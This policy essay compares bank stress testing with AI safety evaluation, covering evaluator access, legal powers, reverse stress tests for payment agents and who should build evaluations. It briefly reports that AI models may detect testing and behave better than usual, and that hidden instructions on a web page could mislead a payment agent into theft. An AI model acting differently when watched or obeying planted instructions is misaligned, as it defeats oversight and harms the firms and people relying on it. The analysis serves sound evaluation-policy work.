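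There isn't even agreement on what to test AI systems for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveyed AI rules and guidance and found only two mentions of human uplift testing, which measures what a model adds to what a person could do without it. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appeared four times, in only two jurisdictions.

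This makes it hard to tie an AI result to a consequence. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes evaluations as promising partly because passing or failing one should lead to actions set out in advance. The Federal Reserve's buffer formula does this with a capital ratio. An AI developer would need to agree beforehand that, for example, a certain hacking score requires certain safeguards, and somebody would have to show that those safeguards are enough.

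AI institutes also lack the regular data that bank supervisors have. American banks report on their loans all year, and their supervisors have decades of default records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that evaluations need data, logs and model access, most of which the leading AI companies hold and protect. An outside evaluator typically gets access for one project. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data during the 2026 investigation at OpenAI, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

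Charnock and colleagues want continuous access instead, with a public report at least every quarter. The developer would provide whatever evaluators ask for or give them a specific reason for refusing. This would be the closest AI equivalent of a supervisor's standing reports, though it would still depend on a contract with the developer.

Bank supervisors also have stronger legal powers than most governments have over AI developers. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can demand information as a condition of doing business. Apart from the EU, few governments can make a developer hand over a model. Several of the duties in the survey of twenty jurisdictions come from neighbouring fields. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, expects financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The duty falls on the firm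 that buys the AI, and the company that built it may never deal with the regulator.

An AI model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which was one of METR's main objections to Anthropic's evidence. A mortgage cannot react to a test, but the bank that holds it can, and some American banks bought recession hedges that looked good in the test. A supervisor can find such a hedge in the bank's records, while an evaluator may have no reliable record of what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching.

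The most basic difference favours AI testing. A supervisor cannot put a bank through a recession to see what happens, so it has to simulate the bank. If the bank expects 3% of its borrowers to default and the supervisor expects 4%, they can argue for years and may never have a recession severe enough to settle it. An AI evaluator can run the model itself, ten or a hundred times. If the developer and the evaluator get different scores, they can compare settings and run it again. A success also proves that the model was able to do the task at least once, and no stress test can give that kind of proof about a bank.

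AI testing does involve a simulation at the next step, which is predicting what a model would do in the world from what it did in a test. AISI's test networks have had no human defenders, so a judgement about real attacks has to allow for the effect of defenders. AI is behind banking at this step, because banks can estimate losses from many recorded defaults, while AI has had few serious incidents. A developer's claim that the overall risk is "very low" therefore depends on an argument that nobody can yet check against much experience.

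### Using stress-test methods on AI

Some recent papers apply bank stress testing directly to AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) deals with AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. For the risk from a single agent, it starts from the formula banks use for loan losses.

Suppose an AI agent can pay out up to $10,000 a day. Each day there is a 0.1% chance that it sends the full amount to the wrong account, in which case the firm would lose 60% of it. The expected loss is $6 a day. The arithmetic is as simple as for a loan, but the 0.1% is much harder to estimate. Loans have long default records, while an agent's failure rate can change with every update or when a criminal finds a way to mislead it.

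The paper puts more weight on reverse stress testing, the approach of the ECB's 2026 exercise. It argues that this suits agents because analysts usually can't list the dangerous situations in advance. For the payment agent, a tester would start with the stolen $10,000 and ask which permissions, hidden instructions on a web page and missing checks would together allow the theft. The firm could then remove one of these conditions, for instance by requiring a person to approve payments to new accounts. The method is sensible, but it only covers kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't give their probability.

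*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) is about a narrower danger, that many financial firms will rely on similar AI models and make the same mistake at the same time. It proposes a "Macroprudential AI Stress Test", in which an authority would give all firms' models the same extreme signal, measure how alike the models are, and estimate how their trades would move the market and affect their next decisions. Firms with highly correlated models would face a capital surcharge.

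This idea could be easier to adopt than a stress test for AI developers, because financial supervisors already have the powers, the data and a capital ratio to attach the surcharge to. The case for it is theoretical so far, and according to the paper, its recommendations depend on the assumptions of its model. The idea also covers only the use of AI in finance, so a model might pass easily and still be very good at hacking.

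### Who should build AI evaluations

Most of the bank debate is about who runs the models. In AI, it is also unclear who should write the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four answers.

| Who builds the evaluation | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to help other evaluators develop |
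| An institute with contracted experts | Specialised knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Third parties, with grants from institutes or AI companies | Several groups can repeat the work and try new methods | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

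One proposal is to use nine criteria to choose who builds a particular AI evaluation, first identifying who is capable of building it and then picking the most suitable of them. Some criteria concern the risk, such as how urgent it is, how secret the relevant information is, and whether the builder has a reason to want it prevented. Others concern the method, such as its cost and how much access to the model it needs.

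A test of whether a model could help make a dangerous pathogen would often go to a government institute, because the stakes are high and companies have an interest in a reassuring result. But Thurnherr and colleagues caution against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Much of the work on biological risk can use harmless questions, such as how well a model troubleshoots a laboratory method, and does not require a security clearance. If a danger is close and no good test exists, they would give the job to whoever can finish it fastest. A test that needs many rounds of adjustment to one model may have to come from its developer, or from outsiders with similar access.

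The memo separates paying for an evaluation from doing it. AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models, so there is a case for making them pay most of the cost. But they have a conflict of interest if they do the evaluations themselves, and so does an outside evaluator that depends on them for its next contract. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture are an example of the evaluator's conflict. Public grants would avoid it, but taxpayers would pay.

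Part of the framework comes from *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which studied nine evaluation regimes in other industries. Public bodies, or private ones that they appoint, tend to take a larger part where the risks are high and the information is sensitive, but too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient. Staffing in the bank stress tests fits this pattern only loosely. The ECB test in which banks ran the models used far more public staff than the ECB's own top-down test, so having banks run the models doesn't guarantee a small public role.

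An earlier proposal, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), divides the work according to who is best placed to do it. Model developers have the main responsibility because they know and control what they build. Companies that turn models into products can see how people use them, and governments may have public data on wider effects. This division is a reasonable guide to who knows what, but it doesn't deal with developers that have a reason not to use their knowledge. Thurnherr and colleagues address that problem with accreditation for third parties, rules that could make companies build certain evaluations, and help from public bodies in arranging access.

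Bank authorities have almost always written the scenario themselves, even when banks run every model. Writing a scenario takes far fewer people than checking the results, and it lets the authority decide how severe the test is. An AI institute with little money or access could similarly write the tasks, settings and scoring rules for developers to use. It would still need some access to recent models to judge how hard the tasks should be, since even AISI, which had that access, misjudged the difficulty of its hardest network.
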